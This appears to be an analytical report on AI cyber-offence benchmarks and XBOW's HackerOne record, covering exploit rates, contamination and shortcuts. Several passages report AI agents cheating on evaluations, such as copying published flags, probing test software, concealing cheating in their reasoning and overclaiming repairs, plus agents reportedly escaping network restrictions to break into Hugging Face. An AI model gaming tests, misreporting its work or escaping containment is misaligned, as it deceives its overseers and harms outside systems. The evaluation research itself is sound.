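CyberGym went from hard to nearly saturated in about a year. In the original study, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best result, 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later raised its figure for Opus 4.6 to 74%, so a single model's score can change by several points. CyberGym is no longer among the five cyber evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which include ExploitBench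 and ExploitGym.

In the original CVE-Bench study, agents exploited at most 13% of the flaws. OpenAI now uses 34 of the benchmark's 40 applications in a harder form that gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so OpenAI's results aren't comparable with the original ones.

ExploitBench is more detailed because its 16 steps show where each model gets stuck. Lee and Brumley gave every model three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt and V8's normal defences switched on. One of these defences is a sandbox, which is meant to confine the damage if an attacker corrupts V8's memory. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage at least once.

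| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 produced crashes for 27 flaws and Mythos Preview for 37, so a test that stopped at crashes would have shown only a moderate difference. At the last stage, where the model has to run its own code, GPT-5.5 succeeded on none and Mythos Preview on 18. GPT-5.5's zero is partly a result of the set-up, because it succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's harness. Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost an average of $204 each, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw on which it succeeded. Google offers $10,000 to the first person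 who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

Other models have since caught up. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* relays a comparison by OpenAI that gives 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. The 74.2% must be an average of the steps completed, with partial credit for half-finished exploits, because Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws (44%), or 21 counting a second round in which the harness prompted it to keep going. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

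On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit per task and most defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Raising the limit to six hours increased Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 204, but Opus 4.6's only from 15 to 16.

The researchers then turned on standard defences and repeated the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview again solved 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 again solved 21 of its 120. The defences therefore stopped most of the exploits, which matters for any claim about danger because real systems normally have them on.

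Many runs captured the flag through a flaw other than the intended one. If those runs count, Mythos Preview has 226 successes and GPT-5.5 has 210, which nearly closes the gap. Wang, Schiller and colleagues exclude them from the main score so that every model faces the same task. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the larger counts are arguably the better guide to danger. But the test uses old versions of software, and a model may simply remember another flaw in the same version.

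An AI judge decides which flaw each run used, and this adds a small error. Two researchers checked 58 runs by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts on all 58, while one based on Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted an unintended flaw in the other two. Only the Opus judge graded Mythos Preview's runs. At that judge's observed error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted, far too few to explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

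The two V8 tests also show how much the choice of tasks affects a score. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (44%) but only 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench gave the model the fix, allowed three attempts and used flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. ExploitGym includes many flaws that nobody has shown to be exploitable, and if the model failed a task with defences off, ExploitGym didn't retry it with them on.

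### Ceilings below 100%

A perfect hacker wouldn't score 100% on every benchmark, because some tasks are impossible. Some flaws can crash a program but never give an attacker control of it. A description can also be so vague that nobody could tell which flaw it refers to. Dividing the raw score by the share of tasks that are achievable gives a fairer measure of how close a model is to the limit:

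adjusted score = raw score / achievable share

Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. ExploitGym's builders told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark probably allow an attacker to run code when defences are off. Epoch AI uses the midpoint, 65%, and so counts 584 of the 898 tasks as achievable.

| Result | Raw score | Achievable share | Adjusted score |
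|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on CyberGym | 83.1% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym | 66.6% | 95% | 70.1% |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitGym | 17.5% | 65% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | 13.4% | 65% | 20.6% |

The adjustment divides every model's score by the same number, so it shrinks the room left for improvement without changing the models' order. On ExploitGym, the best model fails five times in six overall, but about three times in four when counting only the cases where success is possible.

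Both ceilings are guesses. If 60% of ExploitGym's tasks are achievable, Mythos Preview's score on the achievable tasks would be 29.1%, and if 70% are, it would be 25.0%. Nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the true share could lie outside that range. Only 239 tasks are known to be achievable, because at least one model succeeded on each. If those were the only achievable ones, Mythos Preview's two-hour score would be 66%.

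Epoch AI suspects that the highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 95%, because the instructions don't make it very clear that the model has to trigger the described flaw rather than any other. According to Anthropic, the best models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any crash counts. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from models finding a different flaw, which is little evidence of weakness.

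### From described flaws to unknown ones

All of these scores measure something easier than discovery. A model given a description knows that the flaw exists, roughly where it is and what kind of mistake to look for. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has none of this information, and the typical fix in CyberGym changes only seven lines in a program of several hundred thousand.

Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the descriptions by withholding them. GPT-4.1 reproduced 141 of the 1,507 flaws (9.4%) with the descriptions and 3.5% without them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of discovery, because a model that found a different real flaw got no credit. But it also leaves out part of the difficulty, because every program in the test contained a flaw that a fuzzer had found.

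BountyBench shows a wider gap between finding flaws and exploiting or patching them. In the 2025 study, the best agent at each task detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 90%. The rates come from different agents, and the models are now old, but the lower detection rate is what one would expect if finding the flaw is the hard part.

CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days. Models found nine of them by accident while trying to reproduce old flaws. Their attempts produced 759 inputs that also crashed the fixed versions of the software. Of these inputs, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and those crashes were caused by nine separate, previously unreported flaws. The nine had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. The crashes also exposed 18 incomplete fixes.

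The other 25 came from a deliberate search. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to attack, with no hint of where a flaw might be. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both models found. By the time the researchers published their results, developers had patched 10 of the 34 flaws, and 4 had received CVE identifiers.

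GPT-4.1's 7 finds amount to one for every 250 programs, or 0.4%. Its rate was 3.5% on old versions with a known flaw when it was given no description of the flaw. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing the same projects, so the easiest flaws were probably gone, and many of the programs may have had no flaws the model could find.

Wang, Shi and colleagues take the search as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on both the search and the benchmark. The result is consistent with this, but two unrelated tests would put two models in the same order half the time by chance. A convincing check would need a dozen or so models, all searching the same code on the same budget.

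The overlap between the two models allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find, a number that field evidence usually lacks. GPT-5 found 4 of GPT-4.1's 7 flaws, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the flaws that searches like these could find, its 22 imply a total of about 39, and the two models together missed about 14. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 4 shared flaws. It is also probably too low, because a flaw that is easy for one model to find tends to be easy for the other.

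## Contamination, shortcuts and tests on unpublished flaws

The answers to most public benchmarks are also public. People post solutions to old capture-the-flag puzzles, and a fixed vulnerability leaves behind an advisory, a patch and sometimes a working exploit. A model can score above its real ability by reproducing a solution from its training data or by looking one up during the test. Both are forms of contamination, which means exposure to a test's answers. A model can also inflate its score by taking a shortcut, which means passing without doing the intended work, for example by reading the flag from a file that anyone could open.

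Each problem needs its own remedy. A benchmark written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, but an agent may still find the answers during the test, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using answers it remembers, and neither precaution helps if the task has a loophole.

### Answers in the training data

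Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they usually rely on its training cutoff, the date its data ends. If memory explains a model's score, it should do better on flaws published before the cutoff than on later ones.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compares an agent's success on 58 older and 42 newer flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent received the patch for each flaw and had to write a program that triggered the flaw. It succeeded on 48.3% of the older flaws and 45.2% of the newer ones in one configuration, and on 58.6% and 52.4% in a stronger one. Neither difference is statistically significant. Flaws that depend on precise timing, which are the hardest to reproduce, were equally common in both groups.

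The agent reproduced about half of the newer flaws, so memory can't explain most of its success. But the groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the stronger configuration, the 95% confidence interval on the difference runs from about 14 points in favour of the newer flaws to about 26 points in favour of the older ones. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated break-ins, also shows no consistent advantage on flaws disclosed before a model's cutoff.

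Few flaws are recent enough to test the newest models, because those models have the latest cutoffs. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses 40 CVEs, of which only three were new to any of the models with known cutoffs. *Revelio* (2026) uses ten CVEs disclosed after the release of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but with so few, a single lucky success raises a score by 10 percentage points. A model may also have seen a flaw with a late CVE date during training, since programmers may have posted the fix before anyone published the CVE.

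Another approach is to disguise the task. *CheckerBench* (2026) asks agents to write tools that scan code for a given kind of flaw. In 100 of the tasks, it replaced telltale names in the code with neutral ones. The share of tasks for which Claude Opus 4.8 could name the exact CVE fell from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only 3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share fell from 8% to 1% and the success rate fell by 2 points. Recognising a flaw evidently gave the models little help in writing a scanner for it. Recognition might help more with writing an exploit if the model had also memorised someone else's exploit for that flaw.

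The evidence for contamination is stronger in capture-the-flag puzzles, though still not conclusive. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) told an agent to ignore anything it already knew about the specific puzzle and rely on its own reasoning. Its score on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, averaged over two models. They interpret this as a sign that much of the original score came from remembered solutions. However, the drop amounts to 14 fewer solutions in 360 attempts, which could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge.

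### Answers found during the test

Logs are more useful for catching lookups because they record what the agent did. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solutions across 180 puzzles and three models. The logs contained 71 cases where the agent turned to a published answer, including 63 where it copied the flag itself, so lookups alone could account for the whole improvement. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

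If a model copies a flag from the web, its success is no evidence of what it could do against a flaw with no published solution. Searching the web isn't cheating in itself, though. Human competitors look up techniques all the time, and a criminal attacking an N-day would use a published exploit.

Successful lookups have been rarer in other audits. CAISI had an AI tool search its old Cybench logs and had people confirm what it found. GPT-5 had solved tasks with answers from the internet three times, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so once, but CAISI found no cases among the other models. Agents had also found a flag that CAISI staff accidentally left in a configuration file, so disconnecting a test from the internet doesn't always keep agents from finding answers.

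*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps. In 4 of 124 successful runs, the agent had opened a public security advisory. All four runs were on the same app and had open internet access, while no successful run on a restricted network involved a lookup. Network restrictions can fail, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

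Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, by searching for answers, probing the test software or attacking systems outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor misses some attempts, and they don't measure how much cheating inflates AISI's scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a result and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results it reports.

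Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading its logs. The models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. CAISI warns that manually checking a small sample of logs can miss infrequent behaviour, which is a good reason to have AI tools search every log and people check the results.

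Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. More capable models may still cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often.

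### Passing without the intended work

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of shortcuts. The researchers ran six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and inspected the logs of 1,435 attempts. For each attempt, they identified the first step that really attacked the target and the first step where the flag appeared. If the attack came first, they counted the flag as properly earned. The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

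| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out the answer in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Saw the flag without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Simple exposure was about nine times as common as memory and lookup combined, so checking only for training-data contamination would have missed most of these flags.

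Counting only executed attacks lowers the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. This standard is probably too strict, because it also rejects the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, which human reviewers had confirmed. Some puzzles, such as breaking a weak cipher, can be solved that way. The 16.2% is a better estimate of the share of flags the agents hadn't earned.

The unsupported share was 8.6% on the cleanest benchmark and 31.0% on Cybench. In one Cybench run, the agent couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it read the organisers' published solution instead. The finding is a reason to inspect the logs behind a high Cybench score, but it doesn't measure how much of that score was unearned. The 31% shouldn't be subtracted from Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score, for example, because it came from other models in a different harness, with a spending limit of $3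 per attempt.

Milner and colleagues used AI judges to label most of the logs. Security researchers checked 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the flags obtained without a demonstrated attack. The labels are accurate enough to show that the problem is large, but not to separate models that differ by a few points.

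Checking only the command that first revealed a flag barely helps to identify unsupported flags. When Milner and colleagues tried this, their detector picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The same command can reflect careful analysis or a lucky glimpse of the answer, depending on what came before it in the run.

Benchmarks built from real flaws have a similar weakness. CAISI found that several models caused the required harm on CVE-Bench without using the intended flaw. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to use a flaw to make a server hang, but it overloaded the server instead. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several such loopholes.

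CyberGym's comparison of the unfixed and fixed programs can also pass the wrong inputs, because the two versions may differ by several fixes and an input can pass by triggering any flaw that disappeared in between. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks. They judged that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw and that another 10 lacked enough evidence. Excluding both groups lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

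Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the benchmark. In some, the description and the patch refer to one flaw while the original crash report refers to another. In others, the supposedly fixed program still contains part of the flaw, so the test may reject an input that triggers the intended flaw. The errors can therefore lower the score as well as inflate it. An AI model made most of the judgements about which flaw an input had triggered, and nobody has independently validated them.

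Developers of newer benchmarks have responded by checking how the agent succeeded as well as whether it did. *CyberBinGym* (2026) counts an exploit only if the agent retrieves the flag and its log passes an audit. ExploitGym uses AI judges for the same purpose. Two judges reviewed 313 successful runs and agreed on 93.9%, and the rest went to human reviewers.

A run that fails this check may still show considerable skill, in which case it is evidence of danger, unlike a flag copied from a website. Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the ExploitGym logs and found that agents had often noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. A few agents concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another.

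### Live competitions

Tests can avoid published answers by using puzzles that nobody has solved yet. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five online competitions in 2025. All the agents shared one team account so that they wouldn't fill the scoreboard. Software between the agents and the competition tracked each agent's progress separately and forwarded only the first correct answer to each puzzle.

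The agents, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved an average of 6.3% of the live puzzles within three attempts. On NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, they solved 14.4%. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. The events had broadly similar difficulty ratings on CTFtime, the site that tracks these competitions, but those ratings apply to whole events and are only a rough guide. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes.

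The competitions ended before the runs could be repeated often enough to calculate reliable error margins. The three models ranked in the same order on both tests, so the older benchmark might still have been useful for comparing them. These models are now far behind the frontier, and the gap between scores on the two tests may be quite different for current models.

### Five nonpublic environments

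In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real flaws with no published solution. They built five environments, each with a target program and a set of tests. Four were based on flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a modified protocol they had constructed. The flaws included some that they had reported privately to the software's makers and that were still unpatched during the tests.

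Agents had three hours to attack the software or repair it. Some got only basic instructions, and others also got a hint about where in the code to look. Fixed programs, not AI judges, graded the results from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the software working. Heldt and colleagues kept 254 of 288 task records: 80 attacks, 97 repairs and 77 runs that asked for both. They excluded the other 34 because of how the runs had ended, without regard to their scores.

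The comparison between attack and repair uses seven combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The attack scores are above zero in every environment. No solutions to these specific flaws were public, so the scores are good evidence that the agents could make progress without copying or remembering one. The scores include partial credit, so the 60% score in environment D1 doesn't show that the agents fully exploited 60% of the flaws there.

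These scores reflect more than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 on attacks, while three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, averaged between 0.52 and 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is surprising because the model nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and differences in harness or settings may partly explain it. In a separate experiment, the newer GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.12 over 17 attacks.

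Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 attacked 201 of them successfully (96%), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 (77%). For several reasons, comparing these rates with an average of about 0.36 in the nonpublic environments doesn't show that contamination caused the difference.

None of the three systems was among the seven tested on the nonpublic flaws. The tasks also differed. For the public flaws, the agent received a crash report and had to reproduce the crash, which is usually much easier than building a full attack. Attacks on public flaws were scored pass or fail, whereas a 0.36 in the nonpublic environments is an average of partial scores. The researchers also chose the nonpublic software because they knew it well, so it isn't a random sample. Heldt and colleagues state that the difference can't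 isolate the effect of disclosure. The cutoff comparison in *Patch-to-PoC* is better suited to measuring that effect, despite its small sample, because it holds the model, the type of task and the scoring constant.

The repair results give reason to doubt an agent's own account of its work. In 9 of 12 nonpublic cases where an agent claimed a complete repair, the repair earned less than full marks. In another experiment, where attackers and defenders took turns, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Some of those wins came from repairs that broke the software, so the figure isn't a count of successful new attacks.

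### The cost of secrecy

Keeping a test private protects its answers but makes its results harder to check. Ding and Wu could find 338 inconsistent tasks in CyberGym because the benchmark is public. Nobody outside AISI can check its private puzzles in this way. Private tests can also contain shortcuts. CAISI found the loopholes in CVE-Bench while using its own nonpublic version, which combined some of the public tasks with private ones.

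A private test isn't completely private. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally have to send the tasks to its developer's servers and rely on the developer not to train on them. Tests built on unpatched flaws also go out of date once someone publishes the fix.

Heldt and colleagues have released anonymised results and the scripts that produce their tables, so anyone can check the arithmetic. They keep the code, exploits and logs private, but other researchers can apply for controlled access. Results from a live competition are even harder to check, because nobody can repeat it under the original conditions once the solutions are public.

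Newly generated tasks are easier to share, because researchers can publish the generator and still produce fresh tasks for each model. Heldt and colleagues mention one such tool, AutoBaxBuilder, which creates programming tasks and checks both their function and their security. But models tested on different tasks are harder to compare, and generated flaws may be as unrealistic as the automatically injected bugs that fuzzers found easily.

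### Zero-days and variants

A true zero-day, meaning one that nobody has written about publicly, avoids both forms of contamination because there is no advisory, patch or exploit for the model to have memorised or to find online. The model may well have seen the faulty code in training, but it still has to notice the flaw.

It is hard to prove that nobody had written about a flaw before an AI agent found it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running MobileCybench, and the software's maintainers have confirmed 12 of them. The researchers call a flaw new only if they can't match it to an earlier public record. They don't call a flaw that their agents exploited in the ownCloud app new, because its advisory had been public since 2023. This test is stricter than checking only whether a flaw was published after the model's training cutoff, since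 an agent can look up later advisories.

Even that rule leaves a doubt about variants, which are new flaws that closely resemble published ones. Programmers copy code, so the same mistake may appear in several places, and a fix may correct only one of them. Ding and Wu judged that 178 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (12%) had incomplete fixes, which left the same mistake in duplicate or neighbouring code or added too weak a check.

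A model that remembers a published flaw could search for the same mistake in nearby code and find an unreported vulnerability. Ding and Wu acknowledge that whether two such mistakes count as one flaw or two is often a matter of interpretation. The vulnerability would still be dangerous, because an attacker could use it and no patch would exist. Finding it would also take some skill, and human researchers search in the same way. But it would be weaker evidence that the model could find an unfamiliar kind of flaw in code with no helpful precedent. Anyone announcing a zero-day could make it easier to interpret by naming the most similar published flaw and saying whether the model had seen or mentioned that flaw during the search.

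## Bug bounty rankings: the XBOW record

A company that runs a bug bounty programme pays outsiders for the reports it accepts of vulnerabilities in its software or websites. It publishes rules on what they may test and how. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free tool for transferring data, used to pay roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. Other organisations run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but pay nothing.

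HackerOne hosts both kinds of programme and ranks the people who send in reports. Its rankings are attractive as evidence about AI because the targets are live systems and their owners decide whether a finding counts. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW, built by a startup of the same name, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The startup had already tested XBOW against professional hackers on a benchmark, so the same product has both real-world and benchmark results.

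### What earns reputation

HackerOne ranks people by reputation. Everyone starts with 100 points, then gains or loses points depending on how each report ends. The rules below come from HackerOne's *Reputation*, and the definitions come from its *Report States*.

| Outcome | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | The owner has confirmed the flaw, or has fixed it | +7 |
| Duplicate | The owner already knew about the flaw | −5 to +2 |
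| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue | −5, or 0 if the reporter withdraws it |
| Spam | The report is invalid, incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. A valid report that earns a top bounty therefore brings 57 points, while eight valid reports to unpaid programmes bring 56. (HackerOne's most basic unpaid programmes, called Essential, earn no reputation.)

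The penalties do little to discourage people from submitting reports in bulk. Suppose someone sends many reports to unpaid programmes, and each is either accepted for 7 points or rejected for a loss of 5. They gain points on average as long as the owners accept more than 5/12 (about 42%) of the reports. They lose no points for informative reports.

Years before XBOW arrived, HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that its reputation score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity". It introduced two averages alongside the score, Signal (average reputation earned per report) and Impact (average reputation earned per bounty).

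### The benchmark of 2024

Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, described the earlier test in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (2024). The company hired penetration-testing firms, which attack clients' systems with permission, to write 104 new web-hacking tasks, each with a flag to capture. Five professional testers then had 40 hours to solve as many as they could, and XBOW attempted the same tasks without human help.

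XBOW and the most senior tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85% of the tasks. The next most senior tester solved 59%. Together, the five human testers solved 87.5%, three more tasks than XBOW alone.

XBOW took 28 minutes and the testers had 40 hours, but the two times are a poor comparison. Working on one task at a time, XBOW would have averaged 16 seconds per task, so it almost certainly worked on many at once. The testers had an average of 23 minutes per task and may have run out of time on some they could have solved.

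The results by difficulty are more informative than the overall tie with Muttis. XBOW beat everyone on the easy and medium tasks and came second to Muttis on the hardest. The tasks were new, so contamination probably doesn't explain XBOW's score. But the tie was with a single person, in a test that XBOW's maker designed, and every task contained a flaw to find.

The company next used XBOW to look for zero-days in open-source web applications, where XBOW could read the source code. Sceptics asked how it would do on live websites without the code, so the company entered it on HackerOne.

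### Reading the published counts

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of the system's reports in June 2025. It puts the total at nearly 1,060, but the status categories add up to 1,044, and the post doesn't explain the difference.

| Status | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
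| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Owners had accepted the 433 resolved and triaged reports, which is 41% of the total. They had not yet decided on 158 reports, and had accepted 49% of the 886 they had decided on. If they accepted all of those 158, the overall share would rise to 57%.

The same post's counts contradict its statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real, actionable security issue. Owners had closed 209 reports as requiring no action, and nobody had yet validated the 33 new ones.

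An acceptance rate of 49% doesn't mean that XBOW was wrong half the time, however. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Many of the informative reports, according to XBOW, concerned kinds of flaw that the programme's rules excluded. If all the duplicates and informative reports were technically correct, the true positive rate among decided reports would be 96%. That is an upper limit, since a duplicate can also repeat an invalid report. But it fits the false-positive rate of 0–10%, depending on the type of flaw, that de Moor gave in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*

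The curl project confirmed vulnerabilities in 15.4% of the 477 reports it received between April 2019 and late 2024, which gives a rough human baseline. XBOW's rate was much higher, but its targets were different and probably easier, since curl is small and heavily tested.

XBOW's post reports that owners rated the previous 90 days' submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 ratings exceed the 433 reports that owners had accepted in XBOW's entire time on the platform, so at least 452 of them must belong to reports that nobody had accepted. The 296 high and critical ratings therefore can't be read as 296 serious flaws.

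The bounties suggest more modest findings. CyberScoop gives XBOW a score of around 17, which is almost certainly its Impact, since that average runs from 0 to 50. The smallest bounties earn 10 points and any bounty above a programme's average earns at least 25, so an average of 17 means that fewer than half of XBOW's bounties were above average for their programmes. New programmes complicate this slightly, because HackerOne gives each of their first ten bounties 10 points regardless of size.

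### What first place measured

The June announcement concerned the US ranking, which includes only people who choose to list the US as their country. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. In August the company announced that XBOW had also ranked first globally for the second quarter, so the result didn't depend on leaving out foreign competitors.

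The share of the score that came from unpaid programmes matters more, but XBOW hasn't published it. It does say that most of the 303 triaged reports went to unpaid disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but didn't go on to fix it. Unpaid programmes therefore accounted for at least a third of all accepted reports, and possibly much more. A flaw reported to an unpaid programme can be just as serious, but the best human hackers have less reason to look there, so easy flaws may survive longer. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* has separate rankings for paid and unpaid programmes, which would be a better basis for comparing XBOW with professional hackers.

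XBOW also had a lot of help choosing targets. The company's staff built software that read the programmes' rules, grouped near-identical websites and scored the rest by how promising they seemed. Some of this needed manual curation. One programme that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. Choosing good targets is a skill in bug hunting, and here the company's engineers supplied part of it.

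People were also involved at the end of the process, because HackerOne's rules required XBOW's security team to review each finding before submission. The published counts therefore reflect the combined work of the system and its reviewers. XBOW hasn't said how many findings the reviewers rejected. Its staff also withdrew most of the 36 reports that ended as not applicable, which avoided the five-point penalty.

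XBOW automated much of the checking with validators, programs that test whether a claimed flaw is real, for instance by opening the affected page in a browser and seeing what happens. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who had earlier worked on LAVA's planted bugs, helped build the system. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that he credits XBOW's success to such checks and advises against relying on a language model's output as evidence that a vulnerability exists.

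Validators also help to explain which kinds of flaws XBOW found. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that such systems do best on flaws that are easy to test for and easy for software to confirm. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said that they excel in volume but not yet in business impact. For example, a refund process that lets a customer claim the same money twice may not cause a malfunction that a program could detect. De Moor disputed that XBOW found only simple flaws, and the company points to a previously unknown vulnerability in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 machines. Both sides had a commercial interest in the question, HackerOne because its business depends on companies continuing to pay for human researchers.

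XBOW could scan thousands of websites at once, which no individual can do by hand. If all 433 accepted reports earned the standard 7 points, they brought in 3,031 points before any points for bounties. A person whose reports all earned top bounties would need 54 to match that. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run, so the ranking wasn't evidence that AI was a cheaper way to find these flaws.

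XBOW's best reply to its critics is that the owners of the software judged its reports, and they had no reason to favor the company. XBOW also points out that it started without the backlog that established hackers have. HackerOne resets its ranking every three months and awards points when the owner accepts a report, so established hackers begin a quarter with earlier reports that can still earn points.

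Both points are fair, and together with the 433 accepted reports they are strong evidence that XBOW could find real flaws on live websites without seeing the code. The rank is much weaker evidence that XBOW was as skilled as the best human hackers. A less skilled system could have come first by finding common flaws quickly and accurately and submitting enough valid reports.

XBOW showed similar strengths on the benchmark and on HackerOne. It did best on the easier benchmark tasks in 2024, and its HackerOne record a year later consisted of many accepted reports with fairly modest bounties. That record was less impressive than the 85% tie with Muttis alone would have led people to expect. The two results can't be compared directly because HackerOne's targets have no known set of flaws like the benchmark's 104. XBOW hasn't published how many websites it scanned, but if it scanned 10,000, the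 433 accepted reports came from at most about 4% of them.

### Separate rankings and new entrants

HackerOne admitted its first AI "hackbots" in February 2025, under special rules. On August 5 it began to rank individuals separately from collectives, a category that includes AI companies. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had venture funding and several people behind it, which made comparison with a lone hacker awkward. Individuals who use AI still compete with other individuals, so the change mainly separates companies from people rather than AI from humans.

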